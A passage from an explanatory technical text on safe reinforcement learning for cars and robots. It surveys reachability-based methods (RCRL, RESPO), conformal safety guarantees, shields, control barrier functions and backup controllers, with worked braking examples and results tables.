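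Yu and colleagues tested the method on the double integrator, a standard test system that models an object moving along a line. The controller chooses an acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5 and must keep both position and speed between −5 and 5. An object at position 4 moving outwards at speed 2 is within both limits, but it needs 4 units of distance to stop and has only 1. Because the system has only two variables, a grid solver can calculate the true feasible set, and the learned set matched it closely.

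They also trained a simulated drone to follow a circle, part of which lay outside the permitted range of heights. RCRL tracked the circle accurately within the permitted range and finished training with no violations. A controller using a control barrier function (CBF), which limits how fast a system may approach the boundary of its safe states, also avoided violations but moved only horizontally. Its designers had to choose the form of the CBF beforehand, so the result reflects that choice as much as it reflects CBFs in general.

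RCRL assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true on a real road. Suppose the car is 40 metres from the wall, and there is a one-in-ten chance that the road is wet enough to reduce its braking rate to 4 m/s². The car needs 33.3 metres to stop if the road is dry and 50 if it is wet. It would be wrong to call this state feasible or to treat a crash as certain.

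Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. Their method, RESPO, estimates φ(s), the chance that the system will enter an unsafe state at some point after s:

$$\phi(s) = \max\left\{\mathbb{1}[s\ \text{is unsafe}],\ \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s')\right]\right\}$$

The first term is 1 if the state is already unsafe and 0 otherwise. The second is the average of φ over the states that may come next. For the car on the possibly wet road, φ is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The feasible set consists of the states where φ is zero under the safest policy.

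RESPO then uses this probability to balance the two goals. If R(s) is the expected return from state s, C(s) is the expected discounted total of constraint costs, and φ* is the value of φ under the safest policy, the objective is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s)\,\bigl(1-\phi^{*}(s)\bigr) - C(s)\,\phi^{*}(s)\right]$$

The policy is trained only to maximize reward where φ* is 0, with a separate constraint that C be zero, and only to minimize cost where φ* is 1. In between, it balances the two. The method also reduces each state's influence on the multiplier in proportion to its estimated φ, so crashes that no policy could have prevented hardly raise the penalty. This helps with the paralysis that a zero budget causes. When Ganai and colleagues gave an ordinary Lagrangian method a zero budget, it earned almost no reward, while RESPO earned much more.

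The network that estimates φ must learn more slowly than the policy. If it learns too fast, it measures the mistakes of the current policy rather than the risk under the safest one. If it learns too slowly, the multiplier can grow very large before the estimate is accurate. In tests, both problems produced overcautious policies with low rewards.

RESPO also differs from RCRL outside the feasible set, because it minimises the total of all violations instead of the worst single violation. Ganai and colleagues compared the two on the double integrator, starting from states that were within the limits but already infeasible. The RESPO controller reached the feasible set, but the RCRL controller left the permitted range and never reached it. Once one violation is inevitable, further violations of the same size don't raise the maximum, so RCRL's objective doesn't favour returning. RESPO's objective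 does, because each further step outside the limits adds to the total.

The comparison somewhat favoured RESPO because every violation counted as exactly 1, so RCRL could not gain anything by making its violations smaller, as it could have with Yu and colleagues' graded measure. But the flaw doesn't depend on this choice, since even with a graded measure, any number of violations smaller than the largest one adds no penalty. Ganai and colleagues also proved that their objective leads back to the feasible set whenever possible, provided that the system behaves predictably and γ is close enough to 1.

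The tests of RESPO covered six simulated tasks, with up to 76 numbers in each observation. RESPO generally earned the highest reward of the safe methods, and any that earned more had several times as many violations. In a task where a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, for example, RCRL earned slightly more reward but had over three times as many violations. RESPO reached zero violations in a running task, but not in all six tasks.

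Neither method prevents violations during training. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that RCRL causes more of them early on because it explores the boundary of the feasible set. Ganai and colleagues left the same problem open. They also left open how to guarantee safety for a system that gets only one attempt and cannot be reset, and how to stop a policy from forgetting a feasible set when its task changes. Later work has kept the basic design. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) combines RCRL's objective with diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns the safety values for a swerving or hard-braking car from stored data, so this part of the training needs no new driving.

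### Adding a forecast to what the car observes

A simpler use of prediction is to give the policy an estimate of how soon a violation is likely and let it choose what to do. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025) tested this in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, using 5,000 training and 1,000 test scenarios from real traffic from each of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. They replayed the scenarios in the MetaDrive simulator with other vehicles that react to the car.

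After each simulated drive, the program works backwards through the recording and labels every moment with the number of steps until the next collision or departure from the road, capped at 60. A second network learns to predict these labels. It outputs probabilities for 30 intervals of two steps each, which the policy receives alongside its normal observations. The forecast reflects what tends to happen under the policies that have driven so far, so it cannot distinguish a car that is bound to crash from one that could still brake but usually doesn't.

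Keswani and Bhattacharyya added the forecast to five constrained RL algorithms. The previous section covered three of them: CPO, PPO-Lag and the PID version of the Lagrangian method (TRPO-PID). The other two are CRPO, which raises reward while the cost is within budget and cuts cost when it is over, and P3O, which adds a penalty to PPO. Each collision or road departure added 2 points to the cost. The table gives the average cost per drive and the share of drives that reached the destination, first without the forecast and then with it.

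| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: arrivals | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52 | 88% → 82% | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lag | 2.03 → 1.54 | 81% → 90% | 1.57 → 1.15 | 72% → 66% |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92% | 2.49 → 5.17 | 52% → 71% |
| CRPO | 2.61 → 1.60 | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74% |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25 | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75 | 78% → 85% |

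With the forecast, only P3O had a lower cost and arrived more often in both the Waymo and nuPlan scenarios. On Waymo, the forecast reduced costs for four of the five algorithms, and only CPO arrived less often. On nuPlan, TRPO-PID's cost doubled, PPO-Lag became safer but arrived less often, and CRPO got worse on both measures. Given these differences, a designer could not have known in advance which algorithm would benefit.

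The reported effect sizes make the gains look more uniform than they are. They range from 0.65 to 0.86 for arrivals and from 0.70 to 0.83 for cost, on a scale where 0.5 counts as large. PPO-Lag has an effect size of 0.85 for arrivals on the Waymo scenarios, but its arrival rate rose from 81% to 90%, a net gain of 90 scenarios in 1,000. Over all 1,000 scenarios, that gain could not give an effect size above about 0.3, so the published figure makes sense only if it leaves out the scenarios in which both versions had the same result. The significance tests also compare scenarios rather than the four training runs per algorithm, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if someone retrained the cars.

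The forecast helped more clearly with faulty sensors. When Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the simulated laser scanner, the cost of plain CPO rose from about 2 to over 10 even at fairly low noise levels. With the forecast, it stayed below 3. They did not test more realistic faults, such as those from rain or fog.

All of these learned policies drove far worse than people. Replaying the original human drives gave an average cost of 0.16 on the Waymo scenarios and 0.07 on nuPlan, while the lowest cost for any learned policy was 1.15 on both.

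### A guarantee without knowing the dynamics

Neither a learned safety value nor a forecast comes with a limit on how wrong it can be. Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, obtain such a limit by measuring the errors of a learned model. Their method, ReCORS, makes no assumptions about how the system works and checks a trained policy as follows:

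1. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Running it repeatedly gives a predicted path over K steps.
2. The method compares predicted paths with 1,000 recorded runs of the policy. It finds how wide a margin around the predictions must be for the whole real path to stay inside it in 90% of cases. This step is conformal prediction, a general technique for turning past errors into error margins.
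3. From 2,000 new starting states, the method predicts a path, adds the margin, and counts the starts for which nothing inside the margin is unsafe.

If n of the N new starts pass, the probability that the system stays safe for all K steps is at least

$$\left(\frac{n}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta)$$

Here α is the share of real paths that may leave the margin, and δ is the chance that the 2,000 starts were unrepresentative. Ma and colleagues set α to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. Even if all 2,000 starts pass, the formula gives (1 − 0.03) × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the best possible certificate under these settings allows roughly one run in six to fail. The trained policies violated their constraints far less often than that in tests, but the certificate does not guarantee the lower rate. Strengthening the guarantee by reducing the sampling term from 0.03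 to 0.001, with δ also at 0.001, would take about 3.8 million starts.

The guarantee also requires the starting states to be independent draws from the same distribution that the car will meet in use, so a certificate from dry-weather driving does not cover driving in rain. The controller must observe the complete state, which Ma and colleagues call the most important open problem. The formula also requires the 90% figure to hold for each starting state separately, but conformal prediction normally ensures it only on average across starting states. This discrepancy matters little if nearly all the starting states pass, but it matters more if many fail.

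During training, ReCORS uses the same margins to reward policies whose predicted paths stay clear of unsafe states, and it gradually lengthens the horizon K. Ma and colleagues tested it on seven simulated tasks. In one, a car had to stay within 0.7 metres of the centre of its lane, but it started at only 9 to 13 km/h and there was no other traffic. ReCORS generally gave stronger guarantees than five other methods, including RESPO. RESPO sometimes matched it in the drone tasks, but only because its drone had learned to stay in place and earned almost no reward.

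The guarantees also cover only a short time. In a task where a cart balances a pole, none of the other methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, or one second, while ReCORS had one for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. A car braking from 20 metres per second takes 3.3 seconds to stop. If it starts braking 33 metres from the wall, it hits the wall after 3 seconds, so it would pass a 2.5-second check even though it was already outside the feasible set.

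## Correcting unsafe actions before they are carried out

Constraint costs and learned safety values discourage dangerous actions but do not block them. Many engineers therefore put a filter between the policy and the steering, throttle and brakes. At every step, the filter does the following:

1. It receives the action that the policy proposes, such as accelerating at 1 m/s².
2. It tests whether the car would still have a way to stay safe after that action.
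3. If so, it passes the action on. Otherwise it substitutes a safe action, often the one closest to the proposal.

A filter does not need a good policy behind it, so it can protect a car from the first minute of training.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the test as a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the checker has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. When the policy proposes an unverified action a, the closest safe substitute is

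$$\tilde{a} = \arg\min_{\hat{a}}\ \mathrm{dist}(a, \hat{a}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(s, \hat{a}) = 1$$

where dist measures how far apart two actions are, such as the difference between two accelerations. The checker may reject an action that is in fact safe, but it must never accept an unsafe one. It must also look beyond the next step, because an action passes only if every state it could lead to has a verified action of its own. A car that starts in such a state therefore never runs out of safe actions.

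This is a much stronger guarantee than a limit on average cost, but it requires a model that covers everything relevant that the real car and its surroundings might do. No model of traffic can rule out every collision, since another driver may ram a parked car. According to Krasowski and colleagues, designers often settle for "legal safety", which doesn't cover unavoidable collisions that other road users cause.

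### Shields built from a model and a rule

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought a kind of filter called a shield to RL. The designer writes a rule in a formal language and supplies a simplified model of the system. A program then computes the shield from both before training starts.

The running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. In the model, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and users draw off 0 to 1 litres per second. The controller has to learn to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way the designer does not know.

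The program treats the problem as a game against an environment that produces the worst inflow and outflow the model permits. It computes the feasible set for this worst case, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of that set. For example, the shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres, so opening the valve at 94 litres could fill the tank.

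Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. Masking removes unsafe actions from the policy's options before it chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose any action, then substitutes a safe one if that action is unsafe. Replacement also works with a finished policy that cannot take a list of allowed actions as input. If the policy ranks its options, the shield can use the next safe action in the ranking instead of an arbitrary substitute.

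Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, used masking to limit the actions of a car turning at a junction without traffic signals. The car could wait or accelerate at 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 m/s². At each step, a program predicted the path of every nearby vehicle, assuming constant speed and adding a margin that grew with time. It removed any acceleration that would make the car's predicted position overlap with another vehicle's, and the car waited if none was left. Within these limits, one policy learned to minimise other drivers' braking, and another learned to maximise its distance from them. Both learned in simulation without a collision, and the researchers then checked the learned behaviour on a real car in Mountain View, California.

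### Control barrier functions

This kind of shield works with discrete actions and states. For continuous quantities such as acceleration, engineers often use a control barrier function (CBF), a function h that is positive inside the set of safe states, zero on its boundary and negative outside it. This reverses the sign convention in the reachability equations, where a positive h meant danger.

If h must never become negative, the obvious requirement is that it must not fall at all. That would be far too strict, since a car with a long gap ahead could never close it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a looser condition:

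$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh, where κ is a rate constant. If κ is 1 per second, a safety margin of 10 metres may shrink at up to 10 metres per second, and a margin of 1 metre at up to 1 metre per second. At the boundary, where h = 0, the margin may not shrink at all. A system that starts with h above zero and always meets the condition therefore never crosses the boundary.

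Ames and colleagues apply this to a car that follows another. They require a gap of at least 1.8 seconds' travel at the car's own speed, based on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in kilometres per hour. If D is the gap and v the car's own speed, then

$$h = D - 1.8\,v$$

Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the lead car at a steady 15 m/s. Then h is 40 − 36 = 4 metres. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, and each 1 m/s² of acceleration makes the required gap grow by a further 1.8 metres per second. With κ at 1 per second, the acceleration a must satisfy

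$$-5 - 1.8\,a \ge -4$$

so a may not exceed about −0.56 m/s². If the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s², the filter replaces the proposal with gentle braking at 0.56 m/s². If the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², the filter leaves the action alone. The limit depends strongly on the gap:

| Gap (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Result of a proposal of +1 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
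| 60 | 24 | 10.6 | unchanged |
| 45 | 9 | 2.2 | unchanged |
| 40 | 4 | −0.56 | gentle braking |
| 36 | 0 | −2.8 | firm braking |

In general, with a_des for the proposed acceleration and v_L for the speed of the lead car, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_{a}\ (a - a_{\text{des}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (v_L - v) - 1.8\,a \ge -\kappa\,(D - 1.8\,v)$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared quantity under linear constraints. Computers solve such problems quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related controllers have run 200 to 1,000 times per second on walking robots and scale-model cars. The same inequality applies whatever the other vehicle is, so h could also measure the distance from a pursuer.

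### Testing every place the car could reach

A control barrier function (CBF) uses a formula instead of prediction, but there may be no known formula that suits a complicated machine. The alternative is to calculate an action's reachable set, which contains every state the system could end up in, given the uncertainty about how it will respond. An action is safe if none of these states involves hitting an obstacle and the system can still stop afterwards.

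Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 metres from a wall, and its brakes can slow it by 5 to 6 m/s², depending on the road. The policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² for one second. The car would cover 20.5 metres in that second and then need another 36.8 to 44.1 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall even with the strongest braking. The filter therefore substitutes the closest action that passes its test, which is braking at just over 3.6 m/s² for that second. Even if the brakes could then slow the car by only 5 m/s², it would stop before the wall.

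*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (Selim, Alanwar and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for correcting unsafe actions in robots whose equations of motion are unknown. The policy proposes a sequence of actions. The method then uses recorded movements of the robot to calculate a region for each step that is certain to contain the robot's true position, if its assumptions hold. If any region touches an obstacle, the method tries to adjust the plan until all of them are clear. Every accepted plan must also end in a stop. If no adjustment works, the robot performs a failsafe manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill. Otherwise it carries out the first action and plans again. The policy also receives a penalty for each unsafe proposal.

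In simulations of a wheeled robot, two kinds of drone and a simple moving point, this method did better than the other safe RL methods that Selim and colleagues tested. However, they assumed that the obstacles stay still, that the robot perceives them accurately and that it can always brake to a stop. A car in traffic can usually brake to a stop, but many of the obstacles around it move, and it can't count on perceiving them accurately. Selim and colleagues note that other reachability methods can handle moving obstacles, but these methods must also predict what other drivers might do.

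### Brakes that are too weak

The CBF in the car-following example does not account for how hard the car can brake. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a stationary lorry. The required gap is 54 metres, so h is 6 and the state counts as safe. To satisfy the inequality, the car would have to brake at 13.3 m/s². If it can brake at no more than 6 m/s², as in the earlier wall example, the optimisation has no solution. The car needs 75 metres to stop, so it was already outside the feasible set even though h was positive.

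Ames and colleagues solve this by building the braking limit into the function. They derive two versions of h that are positive only where the car can keep its distance using the permitted braking force. The simpler version rules out some safe states, while the more complicated one covers as many states as possible if rolling resistance is ignored. Such formulas exist for a car following another in a straight line, but are much harder to find for a car that can also steer.

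The optimisation can also fail when the car could still brake safely. In the example with a 40-metre gap and the car travelling at 20 m/s, suppose the lead car is travelling at 5 m/s instead of 15. With κ at 1, the filter requires braking at 6.1 m/s², slightly more than the brakes can deliver. Yet full braking at 6 m/s² would keep h above 2.5 metres throughout. Raising κ to 1.1 reduces the required braking to 5.9 m/s², which is within the brakes' limit. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) reports the same sensitivity in a simulation of a car following a braking car. Adjusting the constants while driving kept the optimisation solvable and the car safe for the full 50 seconds.

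Several obstacles together can leave a car with no permitted action, even if each alone would not. *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis (Cano Córdoba, 2025), describes a parking system that runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and permits only the actions that all the shields allow. One shield might require the car to accelerate while another requires it to brake. This never happened in the thesis's simulations, where hard braking at low speed was nearly always safe, but the design does not rule it out. A system therefore needs a rule for what to do when no action is permitted, such as handing control to a backup controller for several steps.

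### Models that do not match the road

A filter guarantees safety only while its surroundings behave as its model allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to build their shields, the controller wins if the surroundings ever do something the model excludes, whatever happens next. The water tank's model excludes an inflow of 3 litres per second, for example, so if that happened, the shield could let the tank overflow even though its proof contains no error.

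Small errors in a CBF's model usually do less damage. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) studies the same car-following function on a road whose slope is missing from the controller's model. A downhill slope of 5% adds about 0.5 m/s² to the car's acceleration. With κ at 1 per second, the gap can fall up to 0.9 metres short of the required distance. The condition becomes stricter as h falls, so it eventually balances the error, and a larger κ makes the shortfall smaller. Overestimating the brakes' strength is more dangerous, because the filter may then require a correction that the car cannot carry out.

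Other people's behaviour is the hardest part to model. Isele and colleagues assume that drivers follow a typical pattern and are not adversarial. Under this assumption, the chance that a vehicle strays more than k standard deviations in the dangerous direction is at most 1/(2k²), or about 1.4% per vehicle for the six standard deviations they aim for. The true figure is probably much lower, because the bound must also hold for very irregular behaviour. Still, the bound falls far short of proving that collisions cannot happen, even when none occur in simulation, and it does not apply to a driver who wants to hit the car.

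### Observations that arrive late

Cameras, radar and computers take time, so a filter works with slightly outdated measurements. In the car-following example, suppose the 40-metre gap was measured half a second ago. The gap is closing at 5 m/s, so it is now 37.5 metres and h is 1.5 instead of 4. The car should brake at 1.9 m/s², but a filter that ignores the delay lets it brake at as little as 0.56 m/s². False sensor readings from an attacker could cause the same kind of error.

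Cano Córdoba's thesis extends shields to allow for such delays. The shield uses the last observation and the car's actions since then to work out every state that the car and its surroundings could now be in. It permits an action only if that action is safe in all of them. The program that builds the shield first solves the game without a delay, then uses each solution to solve the game with one more step of delay.

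The thesis tested these shields in the CARLA simulator, in work first published in 2023. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used the simulator's standard automatic driver, which they had modified to drive recklessly, rather than an RL policy. In one test, two cars approached a junction without traffic lights. The model recorded each car's distance from the junction in steps of 2 metres up to 100, and its speed in steps of 1 m/s up to 20, which gives more than a million combinations for the two cars. Each car could accelerate, brake or coast, and the shield had to prevent a collision whatever the other car did. In the other test, the car approached pedestrians who could move 1 metre in any direction every half second.

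The time needed to compute a shield rose steeply with the delay:

| Delay | Two cars at a junction | Pedestrians at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 9 s |
| 1.0 s | 48 s | 34 s |
| 1.5 s | 167 s | 119 s |

This calculation happens before the drive, so even 167 seconds is acceptable. But adding a third car in the same detail would give the model about a thousand times as many combinations.

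The shields prevented every collision in both tests, over a range of starting positions and speeds. The thesis does not report the number of runs, so no collision rate can be calculated. Because the model rounds distances and speeds, the car occasionally reached states in which the shield permitted no action. No violation followed, but the shield's behaviour in such states is undefined. The thesis concludes that the method is not yet ready for use with today's technology.

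### Policies that learn to rely on the filter

A filter changes what the policy learns. If the filter replaces every dangerous action the policy proposes with a safe one, the policy has no reason to stop proposing dangerous actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) describes this as an unsafe policy acting in a safeguarded environment. Such a policy may drive well with the filter on and crash as soon as someone switches it off. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require a shield that replaces unsafe actions to stay on after training, even if the policy is penalized for each unsafe proposal, because the penalty does not guarantee that the final policy will make none.

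The filter can also hide information that the policy needs to learn. In the car-following example, suppose the policy can propose any acceleration from −6 to +3 m/s². Every proposal above −0.56 m/s², about 40% of the range, leads to the same braking and the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate which way to change the proposal. Researchers call this action aliasing.

*Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that aliasing can stop learning altogether. The policy had to balance a pole on a cart while a CBF filter corrected its actions. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of possible actions onto a single one, and the learned estimate of future reward varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range of actions, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. Two changes prevented the problem in every run. One was a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's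 correction, so that proposals closer to the permitted range score better. The other was to base the reward estimates on the action the policy proposed rather than the filtered one.

Krasowski and colleagues also found that adding a penalty whenever a safety filter intervened improved performance. They compared masking, replacement and projection onto the closest safe action, using five RL algorithms to stabilise a pendulum and a drone. All three kinds of filter kept the systems safe, and replacement, the simplest, did best on average. The researchers could compute the safe states for these small tasks in advance, so the ranking may not carry over to driving.

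### Do filters make a car too cautious?

Critics object that a car with a filter that always prepares for the worst will drive badly. Ganai and colleagues warn in their survey that planning for worst-case disturbances can make behaviour too conservative. Defenders usually reply that a filter overrides the policy only near the boundary of the safe states. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a version of this for their shields, which block an action only if the surroundings could then force a safety violation while still behaving as the model allows.

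The reply is correct, but the size of the boundary region depends on the model, the rule and the delay. If the model allows pedestrians to leap in any direction, much of a city street is near the boundary. In CARLA, longer delays made the shield brake earlier and for longer, and it often switched on and off because the dangers it had prepared for did not occur. The thesis also reports how delays affected scores in a simpler game, in which a robot collects treasures while avoiding a child who chases it. A three-step delay lowered the robot's average score from 50.1 to 30.2 with masking, and from about 42 to 27 with replacement.

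The car-following rule can also be too cautious. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s and another driver moves into the gap, 20 metres ahead and at the same speed, as normally happens in busy traffic. The rule requires 36 metres, so h drops to −16, and with κ at 1 the filter calls for emergency braking at 8.9 m/s², which could cause a collision with the car behind. With κ at 0.1, the filter would brake at only 0.9 m/s², but the original example with the 40-metre gap would then require braking at 2.6 m/s² instead of 0.56. κ sets both how gently the car returns to the safe region and how closely it may approach the boundary from inside, so a designer may want different values for the two cases.

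The choice of h matters even more. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses a required gap that grows with the square of the speed. Taken literally, its formula gives a gap of 720 metres at 20 m/s, which would make the car brake for traffic that most drivers would ignore. Isele and colleagues point out that the right amount of caution depends on the traffic. On a quiet road, waiting for a larger gap delays the car by a few seconds, but in dense traffic the next gap may not come for a long time. They leave this choice to the learned policy and use the filter only to exclude actions it predicts will lead to a collision.

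Some researchers train the filter to interfere less. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second policy chooses which part of the action range to block at each step, and is rewarded for blocking as little as possible while keeping the system safe. Because such a filter depends on a learned model, its safety is less certain than that of a shield computed from a model that covers every case.

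A shield can also accept a small risk. Cano Córdoba's thesis tests this with an RL controller that drives a simulated car through a car park with pedestrians. For each action, the shield calculates the chance of avoiding a collision if the car drives as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the action if this chance is at least a fraction λ of the chance for the safest available action. If λ is 0.9 and the safest action carries no risk, the shield permits actions with up to a 10% risk of collision.

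The thesis compared this shield with an automatic emergency brake in 20 scenes of 20 seconds each, all designed so that the car would hit someone if neither system acted:

| Average over 20 scenes | Emergency brake only | Shield only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the brake pedal (0 to 1) | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Jerk, or abruptness (m/s³) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Distance to nearest pedestrian (m) | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.95 |
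| Distance to destination (m) | 13.2 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

The shield gave a smoother ride at about the same distance from pedestrians, probably because it acted earlier and more gently. Using both systems cut the emergency brake's activity from 19% of the time to 8%, but the car braked more overall and made less progress. Brake use varied widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of more than 0.2, so differences of this size could be partly due to chance.

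Judging each action separately also allows small risks to add up. In an example constructed for the thesis, a car can repeat a slightly risky action indefinitely, and the shield permits it every time because the risk of each attempt is below the threshold. If each attempt has a 5% chance of ending in a crash, a car that makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of crashing.

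## Handing control to a backup controller

A filter changes one action and then lets the policy choose again at the next step. That is enough when a single correction, such as braking a little harder, keeps the system safe. But a walking robot that has started to tip over needs a series of coordinated movements to regain its balance. A separate backup controller can supply them. It takes over when the system gets close to danger, keeps control for as many steps as it needs, and returns control to the policy once the system is back in a safe region.

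Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, used backup controllers to reduce the number of falls while simulated robots learn to move. For the Go1, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, they measure how far the robot is from its normal standing posture:

$$D = \sqrt{(z - 0.3)^2 + \text{roll}^2 + \text{pitch}^2}$$

Here z is the height of the body in metres, and roll and pitch are its sideways and forward tilt in radians. The learner controls the robot while D is at most d, and the backup takes over whenever D is larger. At the start of training d is 0.05, so at normal height the backup takes over at a tilt of about 3 degrees. The limit d then grows steadily to 0.2, or about 11 degrees. A tilt of more than 60 degrees, or a body height below 0.22 or above 0.65 metres, counts as a fall.

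The safe region has to match what the backup can do. In the earlier example of a car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s, a backup that brakes at only 3 m/s² must take over at least 66.7 metres from the wall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) separates recoverable states, from which the backup will very probably bring the system back to safety, from irrecoverable ones. Its guarantee adds up the risk accepted at every step, so keeping the total below 1% over 1,000 steps requires an average of less than 0.001% per step.

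### How takeovers distort learning

PPO runs the current policy and then makes actions more likely if they led to better results than expected. This assumes that the policy chose those actions. Suppose the robot is leaning, the learner proposes a long stride, and the backup makes a quick sidestep instead. The robot stays up and earns a high return. If the training data record the long stride as the action taken, PPO reinforces a movement that would have caused a fall.

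Recording the sidestep causes a different problem. PPO divides the new policy's probability of choosing each action by the old policy's, and this ratio can become enormous for an action that the learner would almost never choose. When Daneshmand and colleagues tried this, the training loss reached about 10 million, compared with about 0.001 in normal runs.

Importance sampling, the standard correction for learning from actions the backup chose, weights each action by the learner's probability of choosing it divided by the backup's. Many backups always choose the same action in the same state, so they have no probability density to divide by. With a backup that acts randomly, the correction made the estimated gradient up to 10¹³ times more variable.

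Daneshmand and colleagues instead count only the actions that the learner chose:

$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}} = \mathbb{E}\left[r(\tau) \sum_{t} m_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The left side is the direction in which to change θ, the numbers inside the learner's network, to raise the expected return of the learner and backup together. On the right, r(τ) is the return of the whole run, and m_t is 1 while the robot is in the safe region and the learner has control, and 0 while the backup has control. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the chosen action more likely. If the learner chose 80 of the 100 actions in a run, training adjusts the probabilities of only those 80, but weights each adjustment by the return from all 100 steps.

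Leaving out the other 20 introduces no bias. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of the learner's actions, the backup's actions and the robot's physical responses. Changing θ affects only the probabilities of the learner's actions, so the other factors contribute nothing to the gradient. The proof assumes that when the backup takes over depends only on the state. It does not cover a shield that reacts to the proposed action, because changing θ then also changes how often the shield intervenes.

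SafeExplorer makes two further changes to PPO. First, the learner receives no reward during a takeover, so a state that triggers a successful takeover of k steps has γᵏ times the value of the state in which the learner regains control. With γ at 0.99, a takeover of 20 steps, about the average on the Go1, reduces the learner's future reward by 18%. This gives the learner an incentive to stay in the safe region. Second, the learner imitates the backup's actions, but only from takeovers that succeeded.

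### Results on three simulated robots

The tests used the Go1 and two standard simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and Ant, which has four legs. Daneshmand and colleagues had trained the backups separately to stand and recover from awkward positions. The table gives the average number of falls over ten training runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 8 million steps, or 16 million for the Go1.

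| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no backup | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| PPO with backup, learner's proposals recorded | 1,298 | 51,987 | 1,753 |
| The same, with a penalty for takeovers | 1,135 | 55,202 | 5,410 |
| CPO | 17 | 838 | 37,364 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 9 | 3,586 | 12,859 |
| SafeExplorer | 15 | 866 | 830 |

SafeExplorer had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than PPO without a backup and earned at least as much reward. On Ant, simply adding a backup to PPO increased the number of falls.

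CPO and Lagrangian PPO, the two CMDP solvers, had a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, or one fall in 20 episodes. Both met it on HalfCheetah, with final rates of 0.007 for CPO and 0.001 for Lagrangian PPO. Both exceeded it on Ant (0.103 and 0.326) and on the Go1 (0.956 and 0.377), where the CPO robot was still falling in nearly every episode at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that poor tuning does not explain these failures, but they ran both solvers largely on default settings, so poor tuning remains a possible explanation.

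The comparison also leaves out the backups' falls while learning their own task: 168 for HalfCheetah, 17,723 for Ant and 5,469 for the Go1. Including them shrinks the reduction compared with PPO to a factor of 21 for HalfCheetah, 2.0 for Ant and 2.8 for the Go1. On Ant, SafeExplorer's total rises to about 18,600, far more than CPO's 838, although CPO earned less than half as much reward. However, engineers can train a backup in simulation or in a controlled rig and reuse it. If 40 training runs share one backup, the reduction factors are 200, 29 and 18.

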